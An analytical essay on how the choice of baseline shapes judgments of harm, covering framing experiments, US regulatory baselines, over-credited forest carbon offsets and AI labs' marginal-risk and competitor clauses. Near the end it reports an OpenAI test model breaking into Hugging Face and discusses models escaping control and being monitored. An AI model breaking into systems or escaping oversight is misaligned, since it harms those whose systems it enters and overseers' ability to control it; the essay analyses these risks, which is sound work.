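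A strike by teachers or railway workers is another example. Critics take open schools and running trains as the zero point, so they see the strikers as causing harm. Supporters take decent pay and conditions as the zero point, so they think things were already wrong before the strike.

Sabien suggests saying explicitly where the zero is and asking whether everyone accepts it. This seems sensible, and it is similar to the contrastivists' advice to state which alternative a claim about harm is being compared with. In the artists' case, it would replace an exchange of insults with an argument about what people are entitled to expect.

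But naming the zero won't help if people are measuring different things. One reader of the essay objected that this was probably true of some of Sabien's examples, where the two sides agreed about what happened but not about why it mattered. The strike seems to be such a case. One side measures disruption and the other measures how an employer treats its workers, and Sabien describes the second zero as lying on a different axis. The two sides could agree on both zeros and still disagree about how much disruption better pay is worth.

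The choice of zero matters more when a project is judged on several scales. If a town compares options by a single total, moving the zero doesn't change which one is best. But suppose the town insists that a project must not fall below zero on flood safety or on wildlife. If the zero for wildlife is the present state, the rule forbids any embankment that destroys a small patch of reeds, no matter how many homes it protects. If the zero is what would happen without the project, and floods would have washed the reeds away, the same embankment may pass. Someone who wants to block all change can add scales until every option falls below zero on at least one.

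A third response, in a review posted under *Setting the Zero Point*, is that shared zeros may matter to a culture even though people make them up. The reviewer's example is how clean to keep a shared apartment. If the roommates agree that everyone washes up each evening, they can see who has fallen short without reopening the question every night. They could have agreed on something else, but once they have agreed, they plan around that zero, which gives them a reason to keep it that has nothing to do with manipulation. This reason applies much less to a zero that one side has slipped into an argument, since nobody has agreed to it.

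### How far to trust intuitions about harm

Philosophers test their accounts of harm against people's reactions to particular cases, so it matters what shapes those reactions. If people treat inaction as neutral by habit, an account that sets the zero at inaction will match many of their intuitions whether or not it is correct. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) make a similar criticism of philosophers who hold that acts matter more than omissions. They say these philosophers' arguments ultimately rest on an intuition that certain acts are worse than certain omissions, and that the cases they compare often differ in other ways too. For example, someone who refuses to shoot one prisoner to stop a dictator from shooting ten may be worried about encouraging such threats in future.

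Their own experiments used more closely matched cases. In one that Baron and Ritov describe, a tennis player, John, wants his opponent, Ivan Lendl, to fall ill before their match. He plans to recommend a salad dressing that contains something Lendl is allergic to. In one ending he recommends it, and in the other Lendl orders it before John can speak, and John says nothing. Ten of the 33 participants thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, none thought he behaved worse when he kept quiet, and the other 23 judged neither worse.

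Whether this is a bias depends on whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, which the experiment cannot show. Baron and Ritov call it a bias because it stops people from achieving their goals, as when parents refuse a vaccine that would make their child safer. A philosopher who thinks doing harm is worse could reply that the ten participants noticed something the others missed. Their answers were at least consistent, since recommending the dressing is different from staying silent.

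The disease problem is harder to explain away. Saving 200 of 600 people and letting 400 die are the same result, so someone who prefers the certain option under one description and the gamble under the other has made a mistake, though the experiment doesn't show which answer is wrong. Tversky and Kahneman say that people generally want their preferences not to depend on the frame, but often don't know how to remove the inconsistency. The findings partly support Norcross's view that the conversation determines which comparison is appropriate, because people's judgments do shift with the comparison they have in mind. But many of those people would regard the shift as an error, which is awkward for his view.

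McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on how positive or negative wording affects moral judgments. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 after correcting for unpublished results. With an effect of 0.22, a randomly chosen person who read the more favourable wording would give a more favourable judgment than a randomly chosen person who read the less favourable wording about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if wording made no difference.

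An effect this small is unlikely to explain why nearly everyone thinks that Knight harmed Phil by choking him. But it could easily change the overall verdict in cases that divide people, such as Batman's golf clubs or the visitor who presses button 99. Eggleston's extra buttons show how easily this can happen, since they make the same act look kinder. A philosopher using such a case as evidence could describe it relative to each zero point and give more weight to the reactions that stay the same.

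## How public bodies and carbon markets set the baseline

Officials who publish estimates of a policy's effects need a baseline that different people can apply to different projects. Most use some version of "doing nothing", though they disagree about what that includes.

### The world without the rule

In the United States, federal agencies that propose a major regulation have to estimate its benefits and costs using the Office of Management and Budget's guidance, Circular A-4. The baseline is the agency's best estimate of how the world would look without the proposed rule. This forecast has to allow for changes in markets, in other regulations and in how well firms comply with existing ones. An agency may assume that the future will resemble the present only if that is a reasonable prediction.

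The circular tells agencies to consider using more than one baseline if several are reasonable and the choice would make a large difference. Suppose a federal rule would require the town to rebuild its embankment, and officials don't know whether the crew would otherwise patch it or do nothing. The rule cuts next year's risk by 4 percentage points compared with patching and by 9 compared with doing nothing. If the agency publishes both figures, readers can see how much the estimated benefit depends on what the crew would otherwise do.

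A second baseline can also help when a rule partly repeats what a law already requires. Suppose Congress orders towns to reduce a 10% flood risk to 5%, and an agency then writes a rule that requires 3%. Compared with before the law, the rule lowers the risk by 7 percentage points, but only 2 of those come from the agency's own decision. Under the 2003 circular, an agency whose rule largely restates such a law should measure from before the law. It may also add a second estimate, measured from after the law, for the parts it was free to decide. The 2023 draft revision would have let agencies measure from after the law and concentrate on those parts (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023).

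According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revised circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but the Office of Management and Budget rescinded it in early 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. Cordes (2026), one of the revision's peer reviewers, still favours an update in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. Both versions measure a rule's effects against a world without the rule, so the change affected the details more than the principle.

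Agencies have not always followed the principle well. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, gave the baselines in 72 regulatory analyses from 2008 to 2010 an average score of 2.4 out of 5. Four analyses scored zero because the baseline was missing or unclear, and 15 scored one, which suggests the agencies asserted a baseline without evidence. An agency that wants its rule to look useful has some reason to predict that things will go badly without it.

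### Two meanings of "no action"

American environmental review also uses inaction as a baseline. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, and under its regulations agencies had to include a "no action" alternative as a benchmark. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981) gave "no action" two meanings.

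When an agency updates a plan for land it already manages, "no action" means no change from current management. The Council thought that imagining no management at all would be a "useless academic exercise". When an agency decides whether to approve a new project, "no action" means the project does not go ahead. The baseline for a new embankment maintenance plan would therefore be business as usual, including the yearly patch. If the patch were a new project that needed a permit, the baseline would be doing nothing.

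The Council also wanted agencies to include in the no-action alternative what other people would predictably do. If refusing permission for a railway would lead someone to build a road instead, agencies have to count the extra lorries. By contrast, the do-nothing baseline in the English flood guidance assumes that nobody acts. The Council required a no-action alternative even when a court or Congress had ordered the agency to act, so the analysis can show Congress what its own order achieves. The Scottish guidance instead moves the baseline to the legal minimum.

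These instructions no longer bind agencies. The Council on Environmental Quality has withdrawn the 1981 guidance, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized the removal of the regulations themselves, which the Council had begun in February 2025. According to the law firm Pillsbury, each agency's own procedures are now the main framework. The Act still refers to a no-action alternative, in language Congress added in 2023, but agencies no longer share one official reading of it.

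### Credits for a forest nobody was clearing

Sellers of carbon credits make money from a flattering baseline, whereas regulators get a better-looking report. Each credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide removed from the air or kept out of it, and companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. Many credits come from projects that protect tropical forests under REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation). These projects earn credits for saving trees that people would otherwise have cut down, so someone has to estimate how many trees that is.

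The first generation of projects made the estimate in advance. Leaving out various deductions, the calculation was

credits = (forecast loss − observed loss) × carbon per hectare.

Suppose a project forecasts that its forest would lose 200 hectares this year without the project. The forest loses 50, but it would have lost the same 50 without the project. If each hectare holds 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the project earns 150 × 400 = 60,000 credits even though it prevented no loss. A company that uses those credits against 60,000 tonnes of its own emissions has not offset any of them.

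The table compares this project with two others. The second project also does nothing, but the government cracks down on illegal clearing. In the third, a new road brings loggers to the area and the project keeps some of them out. All figures are in hectares.

| Project | Lost last year | Forecast loss | Loss without the project | Actual loss | Saving against forecast | Saving against last year | Real saving |
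|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, inflated forecast | 50 | 200 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Idle, government crackdown | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Effective, new road | 50 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 30 | −20 | 30 |

Comparing with last year exposes the inflated forecast, since the developer cannot easily change a loss that satellites have already recorded. But it also credits the second project with the government's work and counts the effects of the road against the third, just as it counted wear against the embankment crew. A forecast is the right kind of baseline for all three projects, but it gives the right answer only for the third, where it happens to be accurate.

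The second project's forecast assumed, without any cheating, that last year's loss would continue. Many real projects extrapolated past losses in much the same way. Such a forecast uses the present course as the baseline, so, as with any before-and-after comparison, a project can get credit for trends it didn't cause. This seems to have happened in the Brazilian Amazon, where projects based their forecasts on high rates of clearing from before 2004. New government policies then cut deforestation sharply, which probably made the projects look more effective than they were.

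### Checking the forecasts against similar forests

Researchers have since compared these forecasts with what happened in similar forests that had no project. In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023), West, Wunder and colleagues examined 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. For each site they built a "synthetic control", a mix of unprotected areas weighted so that, before the project began, the mix was losing forest at about the same rate as the site. For example, an equal mix of one area losing 0.2% a year and another losing 0.6% would match a site losing 0.4%. They then used the mix's later losses to estimate how much forest the site would have lost without the project.

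West and colleagues discarded sites without a good match, which left 26. Six of them showed some evidence of reduced deforestation in this early version of the study, and eight did in the version published in *Science*. Eighteen projects had released enough data to check their credits. Their forecasts implied up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the controls supported only 5.5 million. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their emissions, nearly three times the reduction the projects had probably achieved.

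Developers may pick unusual sites, which would make ordinary forests an unfair comparison. West and colleagues therefore also compared active projects with sites that became projects later, because developers had found those sites attractive too. They again found no statistically significant effect.

Later studies covered more projects. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic controls for 52 projects in 12 countries. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026) compared small plots inside projects with matched plots elsewhere. The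 table shows how much of the projects' claimed or forecast savings each study supports. The figure for Tang's study comes from Eos' *REDD+ Results and Realities*.

| Study | Projects compared | Share of the saving supported |
|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues | 18 | 6% |
| Tang and colleagues | 52 | 13% |
| Swinfield and colleagues | 44 | 9% |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues | 23 | 26% |

These four results are not independent, because Swinfield and colleagues pooled estimates from the other three groups, West is one of their co-authors, and many of the projects are the same. The share also depends heavily on a few large projects. Across all 44 projects, developers claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). Without the nine biggest issuers of credits, the ratio falls to about 4.

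A project can protect a forest and still sell several times too many credits. Most of the projects probably did some good. In the combined evaluations, 36 of the 44 lost less forest than their controls, although the difference was statistically significant for only 12. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru claimed to have saved less forest than they had.

Swinfield and colleagues also investigated why the forecasts were too high. Developers based them on past losses in a "reference area" that they chose themselves. In 17 projects with usable maps, these areas were easier to reach and had less forest than the projects. The researchers used travel time to the nearest healthcare as a rough measure of remoteness. It averaged 25.5 hours for one project in Peru and 13.8 hours for its reference area. The researchers estimate that the choice of reference areas accounted for 57% of the excess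 and the forecasting models for about 78%. These add up to more than 100% because the projects' own satellite maps tended to show less clearing, which offset part of the excess. The researchers stress that this division is very uncertain.

This doesn't prove that developers lied. West and colleagues suggest that some made honest forecasting mistakes, others kept the same forecasts for ten years while conditions changed, and some may have inflated their forecasts on purpose. But developers could choose among several approved methods, and earlier research found that they tended to choose ones that produced more credits. The certifiers who checked their work also stood to gain from more credits.

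### The industry's replies

Verra, which certified the projects, disputed the findings. Its paper *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) complained that the study covered only about a quarter of Verra's registered REDD+ projects. It also argued that West's controls were poor matches, because some were hundreds of kilometres away and in different kinds of forest. Projects near Colombia's Pacific coast, for example, had controls in the Amazon and the Andes, and two projects had only one control area each. Verra pointed out that researchers also make discretionary choices, and that their satellite data can misjudge forest loss.

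Later work has answered some of these criticisms. The newer samples are larger, and at least one test found evidence against the claim that global satellite maps miss clearing that the projects' own maps detect, and so understate the threat to unprotected forests. Swinfield and colleagues compared maps of 36 project areas and found a higher median loss on a European Union map (0.26% a year) than on the projects' maps (0.17%). However, West and colleagues had used a different global map, and the projects had not reported enough data to repeat the test in their reference areas.

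The complaint about local conditions is harder to answer, because nobody can match forests on a threat they have not measured. If projects tend to go where some hidden threat is high, the control forests will face less of that threat, and the projects will seem to achieve less than they did. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues asked how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to change their results. They used accessibility as the benchmark because, of the factors they could measure, it had the strongest influence on both where projects were located and where people cleared forest.

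Five of the 23 projects had claimed no more than the study's estimate. A hidden factor as strong as accessibility could explain the excess in five more, leaving 13 unexplained. One twice as strong would leave eight, and one three times as strong would leave six, including those with the largest discrepancies. The researchers call factors of that size implausible and say that nobody has identified one. Still, a factor twice as strong would leave most of the projects with no unexplained excess, so the case against any particular project may be weak even though the overall excess is hard to explain away.

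Synthetic controls are estimates too, as Verra points out, and nobody can observe the forest that would have existed without a project. But methods of this kind performed reliably when researchers tested them on simulated landscapes, where they know the true answer. The researchers also don't earn more for finding that a forest was in greater danger.

### Taking the forecast away from the seller

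The newer rules, VM0048 and ART TREES, no longer let developers choose a reference area. Data providers with no financial stake in the credits calculate the baseline from the average deforestation rate across a whole jurisdiction, such as a province, over the previous five or six years. The older methods are largely gone, but in April 2026 the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* reported that the new ones were not yet fully in place.

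This removes one large source of bias, but the baseline is still accurate only if the near future resembles the recent past. In places without a project, actual deforestation has differed from such predictions by as much as 100%. Random errors would roughly cancel across many jurisdictions, but these errors may not be random, because a government that expects clearing to fall anyway has more reason to join. The prospect of joining might also encourage extra clearing beforehand, which would raise the average. VM0048 still lets individual projects use forecasting models to work out their share of the jurisdiction's baseline.

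California's state-run programme shows how people can exploit a baseline they did not set. It gives most forest projects credits at the start for holding more carbon per acre than a regional average. Suppose the average is 100 tonnes per acre and a landowner's trees are of a species that naturally holds 150. She can earn credits for the extra 50 without changing how she manages the land. *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* recalculated the averages with closer attention to ecology and estimated that 29.4% of the credits it analysed were excess. *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits* attributes this excess to projects on land where the regional average poorly represents the mix of species.

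Swinfield and colleagues recommend issuing credits only after comparing each project with matched forests over the same years. Developers already have to wait for measurements of their own forest, so the comparison need not delay payment. It would make their income harder to predict, which may be one reason REDD+ programmes have not adopted it. Some rules for planting trees and for managing timber forests now use this approach.

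### What control groups add

A control group measures the drift, the change that would have happened anyway. Suppose a similar town with no repair crew sees its flood risk rise from 2% to 10%, while the patched town's risk rises from 2% to 5%. Subtracting the first rise from the second gives

(5 − 2) − (10 − 2) = −5,

which is the effect of the patch compared with doing nothing. Nobody had to forecast the drift, so the crew had no forecast to inflate. Both towns also had the same weather, so the crew gets no credit for a dry year.

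The second town still has to be a good match, and the crew must not affect it. Loggers kept out of a project's forest may move to one of its control forests, which makes the project look better than it is. West and colleagues warn that developers could deliberately damage the control areas, and that a long project might outlast every suitable control area.

Control groups also work much better for forests than for floods, because satellites can record some clearing every year, while a town usually stays dry. If floods in different towns were independent, researchers would need about 435 patched towns and 435 unpatched ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 5% and a 10% annual flood risk from one year of data, at the 5% significance level.

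When a catastrophe would affect the whole world, evaluators have no unaffected group to use as a comparison. Years without a disaster look the same whether prevention worked or the danger was never great, and if the disaster does happen, it may leave nobody to do the evaluation. Researchers can sometimes run controlled tests on parts of the problem, such as whether a filter removes a virus from the air, but they then need a model to estimate how much the filter changes the chance of a pandemic. Evaluators therefore have to rely on a forecast of what would have happened without the prevention, as the first forest projects did. An outsider can write the forecast before the work starts, and can publish a range of baselines where a single one would be a guess, but nobody will be able to check it later against a comparison group, as they could with forests.

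## Judging an AI model's risk against rival models

AI companies also have to forecast harm before it happens, and they can rarely put a credible number on the total, called absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare, depend on circumstances and leave little data. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that companies therefore often assess marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline. A tester who cannot estimate the chance of a biological attack can still find out whether a new model answers more of an attacker's questions than the last one did. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) give a similar reason for comparing an AI system with the process it would replace: the correct answers needed to score either one may arrive late or never.

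### Four baselines

Williams and colleagues list four baselines for an AI model: human performance on the same tasks, the technology of an earlier year such as 2023, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Companies also compare a person who has the model with a person who has no AI.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Suppose a novice can complete 20% of the steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure without AI, 25% with a model from 2023, 60% with the company's previous model, 68% with a rival's model and 70% with the company's new model. The new model adds 50 percentage points compared with no AI, but only 2 compared with the rival's.

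For a single company, the competitor baseline is close to doing nothing, because people would use the rival's model if the company held its own back. The 2023 baseline is an old status quo, but it also roughly describes what would have happened if the whole industry had stopped in 2023. It therefore removes every company's work rather than just one company's, much as the English flood guidance removes all flood work and not just one crew's.

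### A zero that rises with each release

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) warns that with a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available, each new model can look safe because it adds only a little risk, while the total risk becomes unacceptable. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use.

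Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack was 1% in 2023 and each new model raises it by 0.9 percentage points. Suppose also that a company's rule forbids any release that adds more than 1 point.

| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Added to the models already available | Added since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.9% | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Second | 2.8% | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| Fifth | 5.5% | +0.9 | +4.5 |
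| Tenth | 10.0% | +0.9 | +9.0 |

All ten releases pass when each is compared with the models already available, although together they raise the risk to ten times its starting level. The second release would already fail if the comparison were with 2023. A moving zero point also rewards small steps, since a company whose next model would add 3 points could add the same amount through four releases of 0.75 points each. The rule also doesn't limit how many companies may use it. If ten companies each release one model a year that adds 0.9 points, the risk rises by 9 points a year.

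Using a fixed zero also has a fault, because an eleventh model that added no risk would still score +9 for the risk its predecessors added. Comparing a model with its predecessors measures the risk it added, while comparing it with the fixed zero measures the total risk so far, so a company that publishes only one figure gives an incomplete account. The paper recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and be ready to reduce the total by the time it is unacceptably high.

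That last recommendation requires a view about how much total risk is too much. Older industries have had such limits for decades. The engineer Chauncey Starr, for example, proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*). A limit like that doesn't change when someone else builds a more dangerous reactor. Most AI developers have not set one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies, and every company got less than 25% for defining the risk it would tolerate.

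### What the companies wrote about competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks that set out how they would manage the most severe risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred to competitors' models, openly or by implication.

Two developers' policies have explicitly allowed them to lower safeguards in response to a rival. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The first version, in 2023, had allowed lowering safeguards only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April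 2025) has a similar clause with more conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's system is dangerous and lacks comparable safeguards, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. It must also stay more protective than the rival.

The other four were vaguer. Google DeepMind might adjust its security if a model's capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. Microsoft and Amazon measured the help a model gives beyond existing tools, which could include other companies' models. Meta would call a model's risk critical only if a catastrophe scenario could not happen without "this particular model". Read literally, this test would not label either of two models critical if each made the same attack possible, because the attack could still happen with the other model. Williams and colleagues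 say it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons. Anthropic wrote that its own addition to the risk would be small in such a case, and OpenAI wrote that a rival's careless release would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Williams and colleagues suspect another reason is that a company may fall behind if it alone spends time and money on safeguards. No framework mentions this reason.

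Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones, but the comparison usually raises safety standards rather than lowering them. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the state of the art. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

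### Three things to establish

To use such a clause honestly, a company would have to establish that the rival's model had passed the capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards were weaker than its own, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues think each of these is very difficult to establish, and none of the frameworks explains how the company would do it.

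Companies struggle with the first step even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have little evidence except press releases, which can be exaggerated. The second step is no easier, because companies keep some safeguards secret and outsiders cannot see what a developer did during training. Companies also have no rigorous way to measure how well their own safeguards work.

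Companies' mistakes about each other's safeguards can compound. Suppose two companies each block 90% of dangerous requests, each underestimates the other by 10 points, and each is willing to stay just 1 point above its estimate of the other's level. The first estimates the second at 80% and drops to 81%. The second then estimates the first at 71% and drops to 72%. The first now estimates the second at 62% and drops to 63%. As far as either can tell, it has met the condition of being more protective than the other. With accurate information, the condition would have stopped them at the start, so it depends heavily on OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation.

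Accurate information would not help if a rival really were careless. If three companies block 90% and a fourth releases a model that blocks 50%, the other three may each drop to 51%. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets everyone's baseline.

### When the total would stay the same

The third step depends on the kind of harm. For misuse, relaxing one model's safeguards may change nothing, because a terrorist who wants help with a weapon could go to an unguarded model instead. This holds only if bad actors know about the unguarded model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

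Suppose that of 100 would-be attackers, 30 know about the unguarded model and 90 know about a more famous one. If the famous model's developer relaxes its safeguards to match, at least 60 more attackers can get help. Switching to the unguarded model may also be hard if users have to run it on their own computers.

Accidents are different because users don't have to seek them out. Suppose a chatbot with 50 million users gives bad medical advice that seriously harms one user in a million, while a rival's chatbot harms one in 100,000. If the first company relaxes its safeguards to the rival's level, the number of its users seriously harmed rises from 50 to 500, even though its chatbot is no riskier than the rival's.

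The case for judging a model against its rivals is weakest when the models might escape human control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping and causing a disaster, adding a second one like it nearly doubles the chance of a disaster, and escaped models might also exchange code or make each other more dangerous. The reasoning behind the competitor clauses therefore applies fairly well to misuse by well-informed attackers but poorly to accidents and loss of control. Neither Anthropic's clause nor OpenAI's made that distinction.

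### The wording in late 2026

Anthropic dropped its clause, along with the promise it qualified, when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit Anthropic to following those recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

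Under its new policy, Anthropic no longer promises to keep its own risk acceptable whatever its rivals do, so it doesn't need an exception for careless rivals. The policy instead sets out a procedure for using "marginal risk analysis", which it defines as arguing that Anthropic's systems pose relatively lower risks given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because of such an argument, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer responsible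 for the policy. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk others have already created.

The commitments that still mention competitors now raise the safety standard Anthropic must meet. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses that lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary. If one competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, though not necessarily by delaying. No commitment covers a close race against careless rivals, when a company would be most tempted to argue from marginal risk. Anthropic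 says only that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the list leaves out.

The same policy uses a fixed zero point elsewhere. One threshold concerns models that let a well-funded team develop new biological or chemical weapons for which it would "otherwise" need one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release therefore cannot help Anthropic's model stay below the threshold, and can only affect what Anthropic decides to do once the model has crossed it.

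OpenAI kept its clause at least into the autumn. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and another, Astra, seemed close to the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still applied the existing framework when it placed Astra at that level and called for stronger safeguards. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework for its new practices.

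### Why the last to join looks nearly harmless

The word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition matters a great deal, because each developer can say it about all the others. Suppose several developers are each 80% likely to build a system capable of killing everyone, independently of one another. Whoever gets there first decides the outcome. Each has a 10% chance of making its system safe, in which case that system prevents any later disaster. With *n* developers, the chance of catastrophe is

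0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ).

| Developers | Chance that somebody builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |
| 4 | 99.84% | 89.86% | 0.58 points |

The third developer affects whether anyone builds the system only if the other two both fail, which has a 4% chance. In that case it adds the same 72% risk as a lone developer, so overall it adds 2.88 percentage points (4% of 72). Each further developer is even less likely to make a difference.

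Any of the three models could be counted as the third, however. Each adds 2.88 points of risk compared with a world containing only the other two. Together, these marginal analyses account for 8.64 points of a total risk of 89.28 and leave out the other 80.64. Perry's two fires had the same structure, since either would have burned the house down without the other. Williams and colleagues give a legal example in which a man works at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to kill him. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have died anyway, but some courts would still hold each of them liable.

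The effect depends on the risks being large. If each of three developers independently had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total would be 2.97%, and the third would add 0.98 points, almost all of its own risk. Similarly, a second laboratory that is as likely as the first to leak a dangerous virus roughly doubles the danger, so its contribution isn't negligible even by marginal standards. Dividing a small total risk among the few leading AI developers would reduce each share by a factor of three or perhaps ten, which is unlikely to make an intolerable risk tolerable. But if all three developers rely on a method with the same hidden flaw, they may all fail together, and then the third adds little even when the risk is small.

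The calculation ignores the possibility that the developers might agree to stop. Stopping together would remove all 89.28 points. If the other two have stopped, a developer that goes ahead adds 72 points, so anyone who cares about surviving has an excellent reason to stop too. If the other two are carrying on, stopping removes only 2.88 points and gives up whatever the developer hoped to gain. Both situations can last, and a marginal analysis that takes the rivals' behaviour as given will tend to keep the developers in their current one. To move from all carrying on to all stopping, they need confidence that the others will stop. Extra developers make that harder because any one of them can break the agreement, and the 2.88 points do not include this harm.

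The example also assumes that all the developers are equally careless. A more careful newcomer might lower the total risk by developing the technology first, which is the usual argument for founding a safety-minded company.

### Paying for a safeguard that changes nothing

There is still a good case for comparing a model with its rivals. Suppose anyone can download a rival's model that will help design a pathogen. A second company has an equally capable model with a filter that blocks such requests. If every attacker blocked by the filter switches to the rival's model, the filter prevents no attacks. It still turns away some vaccine researchers and takes up staff who could be reducing the risk in other ways. The company would do more good by removing the filter and moving those staff to that work.

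Using a fixed baseline does not rebut this argument, because the difference between keeping the filter and removing it is the same whatever the baseline. Marginal comparison is the right tool for that choice. The mistake is to compare that small difference with a limit on acceptable risk, as if a model that adds little risk must be safe to release.

The argument depends on the filter changing nothing. That is most plausible when the rival's model is already on thousands of computers and nobody can recall it. If the rival runs its model on its own servers, it might add a filter next week, and the company that had removed its filter would become the weak point. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers seems to let companies take openly released models into account when deciding how well to guard their own models against theft, though Williams and colleagues find it less clear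 whether companies may do the same for other safeguards.

A safeguard can also do good by influencing other companies. Suppose a filter has drawbacks equivalent to 1 unit of harm a year and prevents nothing directly, but there is a 10% chance that keeping it will lead the rival to add one, which would prevent 20 units. Keeping the filter then prevents 2 units on average, twice the size of its drawbacks. According to Google DeepMind's framework, some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them. A company could take that as a reason to drop such a safeguard, or to offer to keep it if the others do the same.

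For some safeguards, rivals' behaviour hardly matters. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began monitoring its most capable models for signs of dangerous activity, which takes roughly 20% more computing. According to Constantin, it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Monitoring is expensive, so a competitor that skips it will save money. But the break-in did not need an attacker who could choose between models, so a competitor's unmonitored model would not have been a substitute for OpenAI's in this case.

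## Judging safety work inside AI companies

People also judge whole AI companies against their rivals. Much of this dispute is about Anthropic, whose founders set out to make AI safer and which now competes to build the most capable models. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% if nobody builds very powerful systems, 20% if several companies race to build them, and 15% if a more careful company joins the race. The careful company lowers the risk by 5 percentage points compared with a race without it, but the risk is still 14 points higher than if nobody built them.

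Both verdicts are correct, and they fit together like the two verdicts on the embankment patch:

(15 − 1) = (15 − 20) + (20 − 1), or 14 = −5 + 19.

Without the careful company, the others would create 19 points of risk. Crediting it with a 5-point reduction takes the others' actions as given, while blaming it for all 14 remaining points holds it responsible for those actions.

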